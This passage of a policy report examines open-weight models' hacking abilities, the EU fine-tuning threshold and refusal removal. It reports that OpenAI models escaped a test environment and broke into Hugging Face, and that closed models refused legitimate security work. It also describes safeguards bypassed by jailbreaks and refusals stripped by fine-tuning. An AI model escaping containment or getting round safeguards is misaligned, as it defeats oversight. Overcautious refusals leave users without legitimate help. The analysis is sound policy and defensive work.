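|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building working attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
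| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

ExploitBench tests how well models can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing V8 to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 and well under half as high as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In science it matched Opus 4.8, so someone who looked only at the science results would conclude that it did not lag.

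CAISI ran these ability tests with some of the American companies' safeguards switched off. The public gets the closed models with the safeguards on, so outsiders may be able to do much less with a closed model than CAISI could. GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on how a request was worded. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI sent, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI set, which ask for an attack without stating a malicious purpose.

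SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, or biology tasks with possible harmful uses, that it was given. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. These results are consistent with CAISI's if SaferAI's tasks also stated no malicious intent, which seems likely because testers usually present such tasks as exercises. Either way, refusals offer limited protection in a model that anyone can download and retrain.

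Criminals noticed GLM-5.2 quickly. By late June, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Forum talk is weak evidence of actual attacks, but it suggests that the first attempts at misuse come within days of a model's release.

### Why other estimates run from three months to a year

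Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of the organization's own published estimates. The general figures come from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Date of estimate | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | General, for models that fit on a consumer graphics card | up to 12 |
| October 2025 | General | 3 |
| May 2026 | General, since January 2026 | 4 |
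| July 2026 | Hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

One reason for the spread is contamination, which means that a model's training data includes test questions or their answers, so the model can score well from memory. SWE-bench Verified consists of old problems from 12 popular public software projects, and the solutions are online. GLM-5.2 came within six points of GPT-5.5 on this test but was 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. PortBench may also be harder in other ways, so contamination may not explain the whole difference.

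The same pattern appears across a wider set of 17 benchmarks, where open models in 2026 trailed closed ones by about 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and about 8 to 10 months on private ones. Private tests can also exaggerate the lag, because their owners often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published results on two tests.

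On those 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, but AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk. Both could be true, because Chinese companies have started to train directly for hacking and may be catching up there while falling behind elsewhere.

Unreleased models also distort the estimates. The lag is counted from a closed model's release, but companies often have stronger models in-house. Epoch itself warns that this makes the measured gap too small, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means*. The size of the error depends on the question. To measure how far behind Chinese engineers are, the lag should be counted from when an American company first has the model. For someone defending a hospital network, it should be counted from when defenders can use the model, because one that sits unused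 inside a company doesn't help them.

Small differences in score can also change the estimated lag by months, because the frontier advances in jumps. In Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the next clear step up was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 that November. An open model that scores 149.9 is therefore matched to GPT-5, while one that scores 151 is matched to Gemini 3 Pro, which shortens its lag by more than three months. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the difference between the general estimates of three and four months is too small to prove a trend.

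A model such as GLM-5.2 needs a rack of expensive chips. The consumer-hardware figure of up to a year is the time it took for an equally good model to fit on a graphics card that a hobbyist might own. For hacking, the extra months offer less protection than they seem to, because an attacker who cannot buy the expensive chips can rent them.

Each of these figures gives the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, but the next catch-up may not take the same time. In April, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability ever, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It stressed in July that GLM-5.2's results could not be used to predict when an open model would make the same jump. Z.ai released its next model a month later.

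### A large gain from the same base model

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026. The company kept GLM-5.2's architecture and did not train a new model from scratch. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, all the improvement came from further post-training.

Z.ai built many simulated workspaces in which the model attempted long software jobs, such as finding why a program had slowed down and proving that a repair worked. The company needed more workspaces than its staff could write, so it had AI agents build some of them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the model's attempts. Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a known correct solution and rejected unfinished work. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the behavior that had earned good grades.

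Some of the tasks rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, and Z.ai expected it to improve at that. It improved even more at turning flaws into attacks, which Z.ai had not aimed for. In Z.ai's own tests, the model's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double the previous model's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A developer can evidently double a dangerous ability in two months, partly by accident, without another large training run.

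GLM-5.3's lag behind closed models also depends on which hacking skill is measured. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, Z.ai scored it at 84.5%, slightly above the best closed models, so there was no lag. On ExploitBench it came close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, a model from April, so the lag was about four months. The newest closed models had meanwhile reached 76% to 78% on ExploitBench. (The two sets of tests differ slightly, and Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 is three points higher than CAISI's.) Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined several hacking tests for Epoch AI and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The combined figure is probably the best single estimate, but a defender should also look at the individual skills, because an attacker doesn't need the model to be good at all of them.

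Models sometimes earn points on ExploitBench by exploiting a different flaw from the one the task was about. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the share of points that came from the intended flaw ranged from 36% to 83%, depending on the model. This makes the scores harder to interpret as a measure of one skill, but an attacker could do harm with either kind of flaw.

GLM-5.3 did less well in tests closer to a real attack. The security research firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage scenarios, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had not seen a better result from an open model. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym (12%) within two hours each. Those tasks include attacks on the Linux operating system.

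OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with advanced hacking skills would probably speed up attacks considerably. In September Anthropic's security researchers compared GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests and never succeeded against protected Claude models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models and gain when customers distrust open ones, but the government tests in Japan and the United States support their claims about hacking ability. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI, too, rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

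### Two weeks' delay

Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 as risky. It offered the model through its own service immediately but held back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested it under controlled conditions, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. These precautions were a real change from GLM-5.2, for which Z.ai had published no safety framework. One observer told the reporters Baptista and Chen that Chinese management of open-weight risks was becoming more sophisticated.

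The delay could let partners use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had it, and Z.ai could have cancelled the release if the tests had gone badly. But two weeks is a short time for repairs, and most of the added protections are part of Z.ai's service. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once they had the weights.

The clearest sign of these models' hacking ability came in October. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported an experiment with Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Its developer, Mozilla, publishes security fixes in the source code shortly before users receive them. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computation each.

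That price excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, and similar attempts on Chrome failed after comparable spending. A small-time criminal could not easily have repeated the work in October. But most of the money went on preparation, which an organised group would have to pay for only once. It could then attack each new version for the lower price.

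### On which side of the threshold GLM-5.3 falls

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token. With the usual formula, its base model would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if Z.ai had trained it on a very large amount of text:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^10) ≈ 4.2 × 10^13 tokens, or 42 trillion

GLM-5.2 builds on GLM-5, which Z.ai launched in February 2026, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Z.ai said it pre-trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens. That gives a training compute of 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2.85 × 10^13) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third below the threshold. Epoch AI's estimates for other leading open models of the time are similar, at 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP for Z.ai's earlier GLM-4.7 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

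It is less certain that the finished GLM-5.3 is also below the European threshold, because Z.ai has not disclosed how much computation its post-training took. If all of it counts, as the recital of the EU Act suggests, post-training and synthetic data would have to add 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to push the total over the threshold. That is 46% of the base model's compute, compared with about 5% for R1. Reinforcement learning on long tasks uses far more computation than it did when R1 was trained, so 46% is conceivable. On the published figures, though, GLM-5.3 is most likely below the European threshold. It is certainly far below the American ones unless post-training took more than ten times as much computation as pre-training.

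A regulator who relied on the compute threshold would have classed GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 alike, though one was more than twice as good as the other at building attacks. The regulator could have learned from Mythos Preview, four months earlier, that a model with this ability was possible. How much that knowledge helps depends on what defenders can do in the meantime.

### Whether defenders have enough time

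Helen Toner, one of the two workshop organisers cited earlier, named this interval the "adaptation buffer" in 2025. She argues that governments cannot keep most people from getting a new ability for long, because the cost of reaching it keeps falling, but they can see it emerging at the frontier and prepare before it spreads. AISI reasons the same way when it calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders. Toner and AISI are both making versions of the early-warning argument for frontier-only rules.

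Anthropic put the idea into practice with Mythos Preview by withholding the model from the public and giving access to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Mozilla, one of the beneficiaries, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. An attacker who gained the same ability in August would have found many of the easiest flaws already fixed.

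Yet Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to break into Firefox six times that autumn, partly because each published fix showed where a flaw had been. Mozilla had early access, a skilled security team and a product that updates itself, which is close to the best conditions for the buffer to work. The April repairs were still worth making, and the attacks might have been easier without them. But defenders have to keep working after the four months end. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, and Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow.

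Most organisations are far slower than Mozilla. A repair protects a hospital only after somebody installs it, and some hospital equipment has to be taken out of service for software updates. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, says that Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, have done a lot of good, but argues that open models have arrived before the work is done. A smaller version of GLM-5.3, called Flash, runs on hardware that a person with some savings can afford, so jyn thinks almost anyone can now run attacks around the clock.

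Open models also help defenders, sometimes in ways that are hard to get elsewhere. While OpenAI was testing its models in the summer of 2026, they escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards had made the American models refuse the work. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offers to scan open-source projects for more. It argues that small security teams should not have to wait for a few companies with closed models to give them access.

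Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, goes further and says that the systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, and the Firefox result supports him for now. An attacker needs only one working attack, while a defender has to fix every weak point and get the fixes onto every machine. Over several years, defenders could gain the advantage if cheap models find most of the flaws in a program before it ships. Ament and colleagues decline to say which side open models favour overall, which seems right given how little evidence there is from real attacks. However, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream found hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August.

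A lag of four to seven months is therefore long enough to help the makers of major software, provided they get access to the closed model when the lag begins. It is too short for organisations that take a year to replace a system. Governments could make better use of the lag by arranging that access in advance and paying for repairs at places like hospitals. They could also try to lengthen the lag, but frontier-only rules give them no way to do so when the open model falls below the threshold.

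The official test results came late. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated three weeks after the model's release. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September, about five weeks after the announcement and about three weeks after the weights were due. By then, nobody could have recalled the model, whatever CAISI had found. The time to test it would have been the two weeks in which Z.ai held back the weights, but the European rules don't require a developer below the threshold to give anyone a copy.

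## Fine-tuned open weights and the European one-third rule

While Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights, its partners tested the model as the company had built it. Anyone who has downloaded the weights since then can modify them, and the modified model may behave quite differently. The EU AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", normally the company that develops the model and brings it to the European market, but it doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) use another compute threshold to determine this.

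### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute as the indicator, and expects a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

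Many developers keep their training compute secret. A modifier who doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it uses a third of one of the fixed thresholds instead. The last column below shows how much training text a model with 40 billion active parameters would need to reach each cutoff.

| What the modifier knows | Line in FLOP | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| The original compute, for example 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 8.3 trillion |
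| Only that the original is in the strict tier | 3.3 × 10^24 | 13.9 trillion |
| Only that the original is outside the strict tier | 3.3 × 10^22 | 139 billion |

For models outside the strict tier, the fallback makes the rule stricter for modifiers when the original developer keeps its training compute secret. If the original model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a modifier who cannot find that out faces a threshold 60 times lower than one who can.

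A modifier who exceeds the one-third threshold must document what changed, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. These duties cover only the modification. If the original model is in the strict tier, the Commission presumes that the modified version is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the model's large-scale risks.

The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission concedes that "few modifications" may meet the criterion now, but it calls the rule primarily forward-looking and expects more modifiers to qualify as they use more compute.

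The rule also applies only to companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the large pre-training run as work on the same model, so on its view Z.ai did not create a new model when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

### Ten million tokens against eight trillion

Suppose a company trains a model with 40 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens and publishes the weights. Somebody then fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. The usual formula gives the following figures:

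original training = 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

line for modifiers = (6 × 10^24) ÷ 3 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

fine-tuning = 6 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP

The fine-tuning used about 1/800,000 of the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold. The number of parameters is the same in both runs and cancels out, so the threshold depends on the amount of training text. To cross it, a modifier has to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Some popular methods use even less compute per token. Low-rank adaptation, for instance, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones, which saves about two of the six operations per parameter and token.

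At the 2024 prices given earlier, about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, reaching the one-third threshold would cost $1.4 million. The computation for fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would cost about $2. The actual bill for that fine-tuning is higher, because the modifier has to rent enough chips to hold the whole model, but an individual can afford it.

Crossing the one-third line would not trigger a safety test in this example, because the original and the modification together come to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the strict tier. Somebody who retrained the model on nine trillion tokens of attack code would need documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Releasing the new version under a free and open-source licence would remove the documentation duty. Further duties would apply only if the Commission designated the model.

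Modifications far below the one-third threshold have already produced large changes. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model used about 13 billion tokens, counting repeated passes. Alibaba had trained the original Qwen model on 18 trillion, so DeepSeek used about 1/460 of the tokens needed to reach the threshold. Yet the resulting model beat GPT-4o in mathematics, science and coding. The Commission could still call such a change significant, since the one-third criterion is only an indication, but the criterion alone would not identify it.

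### Removing refusals

A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may still contain the information. Its developer has trained it to refuse, and further training can undo that without adding any information about pathogens.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). In one part of the work, they used a short round of reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA.

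One biology test asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the hostile training, which also taught it biology, the model scored higher than the experts. A regulator who had tested only the released version would have learned almost nothing about the model's biology capabilities.

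Other open models are no sturdier. Wallace and colleagues point out that many already have "uncensored" versions which anyone can download. Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive tampering, but according to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, attackers can consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer. (A step is one update of the parameters, after a small batch of text.)

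People also remove refusals for good reasons. The search company Perplexity retrained R1 in early 2025 to answer questions on subjects that China censors. Security teams want a model that will examine malicious code, which is why Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after its break-in. A ban on removing refusals would affect these users and be nearly impossible to enforce against anyone working on a private computer. It seems wiser for regulators to assume that someone will remove an open-weight model's refusals, and to judge the model by what it can do without them.

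### Adding ability

Teaching a model a new ability takes more effort. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software and at least a million dollars for computation, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to find out how far this attacker could get.

In biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web and collected specialised questions for it to practise on. The model improved on many tests. It beat o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model that spring, by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. On outside tests by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than a web-connected DeepSeek R1. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory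 protocols. The researchers attribute most of the gains to the removal of refusals and to web search, so even here the model's knowledge of biology may have grown only modestly.

The researchers had little success fine-tuning the model for hacking. They trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In a simulated network, none of the models succeeded without hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on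 a live system could not.

OpenAI compared these results with the level it calls High. In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or hacking, even after robust fine-tuning. OpenAI then released the model.

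The company had an interest in that answer, and the study has gaps that could make the risk look smaller than it is. The training sets were small and contained no real undiscovered software flaws, and the agent scaffolds were simple. But Wallace and colleagues list these weaknesses themselves. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

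The hacking result no longer holds as a general lesson. Training on a few hundred puzzles barely improved gpt-oss, whereas Z.ai more than doubled its model's ability to build attacks by training it in simulated workspaces. The added ability seems to depend on the quality and quantity of practice material, and an outsider who obtains good material can add a lot. DeepSeek's distilled models are the clearest example, because a stronger model produced their training material.

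Fine-tuning can also change what a model tends to do without removing refusals or adding ability. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that recommended urgent care in 10.8% of its answers, down from 29.0%. When researchers restored the original activity in one of the model's layers, the rate rose to 22.6%, so the change in that layer explained much of the drop. A clinic that used such a model could miss emergencies, even though nobody had tried to make the model harmful. A test for dangerous knowledge would not detect this fault.

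### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If fine-tuning easily brings out what a model already knows, a developer can try to keep the knowledge out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary data and the others on data from which they had removed documents about dangerous biology.

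Their filter first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training set. The stricter version of the filter left out the rest. The other version used a small language model to check the suspicious documents in the last 50 billion tokens of training data and keep the harmless ones, so that the filter would remove less ordinary science. This filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

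The filtered models did poorly on questions about biology that a weapon-maker might need, but their general abilities did not suffer. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, in as many as 10,000 steps, the protection held up more than ten times as well as the best methods applied after training.

This is good evidence that it is harder to teach a model a subject than to train it to stop refusing to discuss it. But the evidence comes from small models and from multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The longest attack used about 1/600 of the compute that would make a modifier a provider under the European rule, so an attacker could train for far longer without becoming one. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when it was supplied to them, for example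 through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, but none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It roughly halved the data from several biology sources in gpt-oss's pre-training, yet the model did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model without that reduction. The two findings are compatible if half the data is still enough to learn the subject. In that case, a filter would have to remove nearly all the relevant data to work, which is hard for a topic that overlaps with ordinary medicine.

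Moonshot tried something similar for hacking in October 2026. Its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, and the company removed cyberattack-related material from the training because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

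| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement, or 9.5 of the 57 points the model would otherwise have gained. The released version can still exploit more than twice as many flaws as K3. Most of the improvement probably came from general programming training, as GLM-5.3's accidental gains also suggest, and a developer can't remove that training without ruining the product. Even complete success would have done little for defenders, because an attacker could download the DeepSeek model instead.

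No public test seems to have measured whether fine-tuning restores the missing 9.5 points, but there are reasons to expect that it could. According to Moonshot's Kimi blog, K3.1 Pro is K3 with far more post-training, so the cuts presumably affected this later stage and left K3's original knowledge in place. O'Brien's filter was a stronger measure because it kept the material out of pre-training. Moonshot's uncut version also shows that the same base model can reach 90.5% with the right training. An outsider would have to assemble the training material, and OpenAI's attempt with 264 puzzles suggests that this is the hard part. Moonshot said it would publish the weights by 4 November, which would let other researchers test whether fine-tuning restores the lost performance.

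### What the original developer still owes

The guidelines don't specify who is responsible for a modified model below the one-third threshold. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider is, even if it had no part in the change. Based on the EU's general handbook for product rules, a modifier that markets the new version under its own name may be responsible instead. On that reading, DeepSeek would be the provider of its distilled Qwen models, even though it used little compute to modify them.

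The original provider's duties depend on the tier. In the strict tier, it must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones. OpenAI's experiments show that a company can at least look for these effects before release. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, considered whether a developer could instead calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour. They knew of no technique that could do this and doubted that one would arrive soon.

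The developer of a model outside the strict tier has no such risk assessment to extend to later versions, so it does not have to consider how fine-tuning on 10 million tokens could change the model.

A developer may never hear about a modification because, as Orrick points out, the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider. A company that licenses its model to business customers can write reporting duties, audits and compensation for fines into the contract. An open-weight developer has less room to do this, because the Commission's exemption for open-source models requires that people can freely use, modify and redistribute them. The exemption does allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety. Such a restriction might stop a hospital supplier from taking a risk, but it won't stop someone who copied the weights from another user under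 a false name.

Orrick notes that the guidelines also don't specify whether changes made over time by the same modifier add up towards the one-third line, and advises companies to keep a running count. With open weights, the changes often come from different people, each starting from the version before. The final model may be very different from the first even if no single contributor comes near the line.

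### California's attempt to draw the line

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with a different rule for fine-tuned models, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version of such a model would have been covered separately if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, and whoever fine-tuned it would have become its developer.

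California's fine-tuning threshold was three-tenths of its main threshold, close to the Commission's one-third, so it would have missed small modifications just as thoroughly. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens, as in the example above, uses less than one 12-millionth of the compute needed to reach it. The $10 million cost condition was meant to protect start-ups that adapt open models, and it would have done so, because no start-up would spend that much on fine-tuning by accident.

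SB 1047 was clearer than European law about modifications below the one-third threshold. It treated modified copies as derivatives of the original model, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of enabling disasters such as mass casualties. The developer's safety plan would also have had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications. These duties would have given developers of the largest open models a legal reason to run experiments like OpenAI's. Opponents replied that the bill would make companies responsible for what strangers did with their models, and so discourage them from publishing weights. That is a real drawback, though the "reasonable care" standard would not have required developers to guarantee safety.

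The bill would not have covered the models this problem mostly concerns. An original model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP was far below its main threshold, so neither the developer nor anyone who modified the model would have had duties under the bill. In his veto message, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

### Comparing behaviour before and after

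The Commission also received advice on assessing the modification itself. According to the Commission, its Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 and later published six of their studies, which informed the guidelines. In the study on modified models, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest testing the original and modified versions and measuring how much they differ.

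Their preferred method gives each version a score for four broad cognitive abilities and adds up the differences:

distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + |change in ability 3| + |change in ability 4|

Suppose a language school fine-tunes a model and raises all four scores by 0.2, for a distance of 0.8. If a criminal fine-tunes the same model to attack hospital software and raises one score by 0.2, the distance is only 0.2. A regulator using this measure would be more likely to classify the school's model as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unsuitable for catching models that improve at just a few tasks. They chose it because the Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth. Measuring breadth makes sense for deciding whether a product is new, but much less sense for finding a danger.

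The method would entirely miss the removal of refusals, because the model's abilities stay the same. The study mentions that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its abilities do not, but it leaves measuring this to future work.

The same study describes a more sensitive alternative that compares the two versions' answers question by question. It takes the observed agreement between them and corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show by chance:

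similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the versions agree at a level of 0.85 and chance would give 0.55, the similarity is (0.85 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55), or about 0.67. A regulator could apply this measure to questions about hacking or virology to detect a narrow change. It would still need to check whether the answers had become better or worse, because a model that has forgotten virology also gives different answers.

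Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the cut-off for each measure to policymakers. They also consider proxies that are easier to measure, including compute, but warn that different fine-tuning methods change a model by different amounts for the same compute. Regulators would have to establish by experiment how compute relates to change for each common method. The Commission chose compute anyway, and its guidelines base the one-third figure on an expectation and cite no such experiments.

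### Joining compute with a review of risk

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep a compute threshold but also have regulators review whether a modification introduces a new risk or makes an existing one worse. Hacker is a lawyer at the European University Viadrina, and Holweg studies operations at Oxford. They borrow an engineering method that rates each possible failure by its severity, how often it might occur and how easily somebody would notice it. A small fine-tuning run that taught a model to give medical advice could then count as a substantial modification, while a larger one that taught it a company's writing style might not.

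They also want the original developer to test the base model under general conditions, and the modifier to test the new version in the setting where people will use it. If the base model behaves well on a prompt and the modified one does not, the modification probably caused the problem. A public database would record models and their modifications. Small firms would get simpler procedures but would remain liable for harm. Anyone who substantially modified a model would count as its manufacturer under the EU's product liability rules.

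This approach comes closest to basing duties on risk, and it would probably have caught the model that stopped recommending urgent care. But it depends on modifiers assessing their own work honestly and being traceable afterwards. A company selling a legal assistant has good reason to comply because it can be sued, while someone who removes a model's refusals in order to write ransomware will not complete a review of the consequences.

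### The cost to harmless modifiers

The simplest fix would be to lower the one-third threshold. The usual objection, which is a strong one, is that this would burden thousands of people who do no harm. In 2025 Alibaba counted more than 100,000 models that developers had derived from its Qwen family alone. Most developers who modify models are small, and the Commission wanted conditions that are simple to check because so many of them have to work out whether the rules apply.

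A compute threshold also cannot separate harmless modifiers from dangerous ones. A dental practice that fine-tunes a model on 10,000 old emails of 300 tokens each, going through them three times, uses 9 million tokens. Somebody could train away a model's refusals with a similar amount. Any threshold low enough to cover that person would also cover the dental practice, which would then have to write a copyright policy for its own emails.

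The two kinds of modification need different rules. Removing refusals is so cheap and easy to hide that duties on the modifier are mostly pointless, except as grounds for prosecution after a crime. The useful time to act is before release, when the original developer can remove the refusals itself and test the resulting model. This costs little compared with training, so a law could require it even of fairly small developers whose models do well on ordinary tests of programming or science.

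Adding ability takes data and expertise, and the people who have both are more often identifiable companies or research groups. If they publish a model they have trained further in hacking or biology, it is reasonable to ask them for a short test of its ability in that field, however much compute they used. A dentist who fine-tunes a model for dental work would not have to run one. Before releasing the strongest open models, the original developer could also try training them to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did. A full attempt can cost millions of dollars in staff and computation, which is too much to demand of every university that publishes a model.

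## What scaffolds and elicitation draw from smaller models

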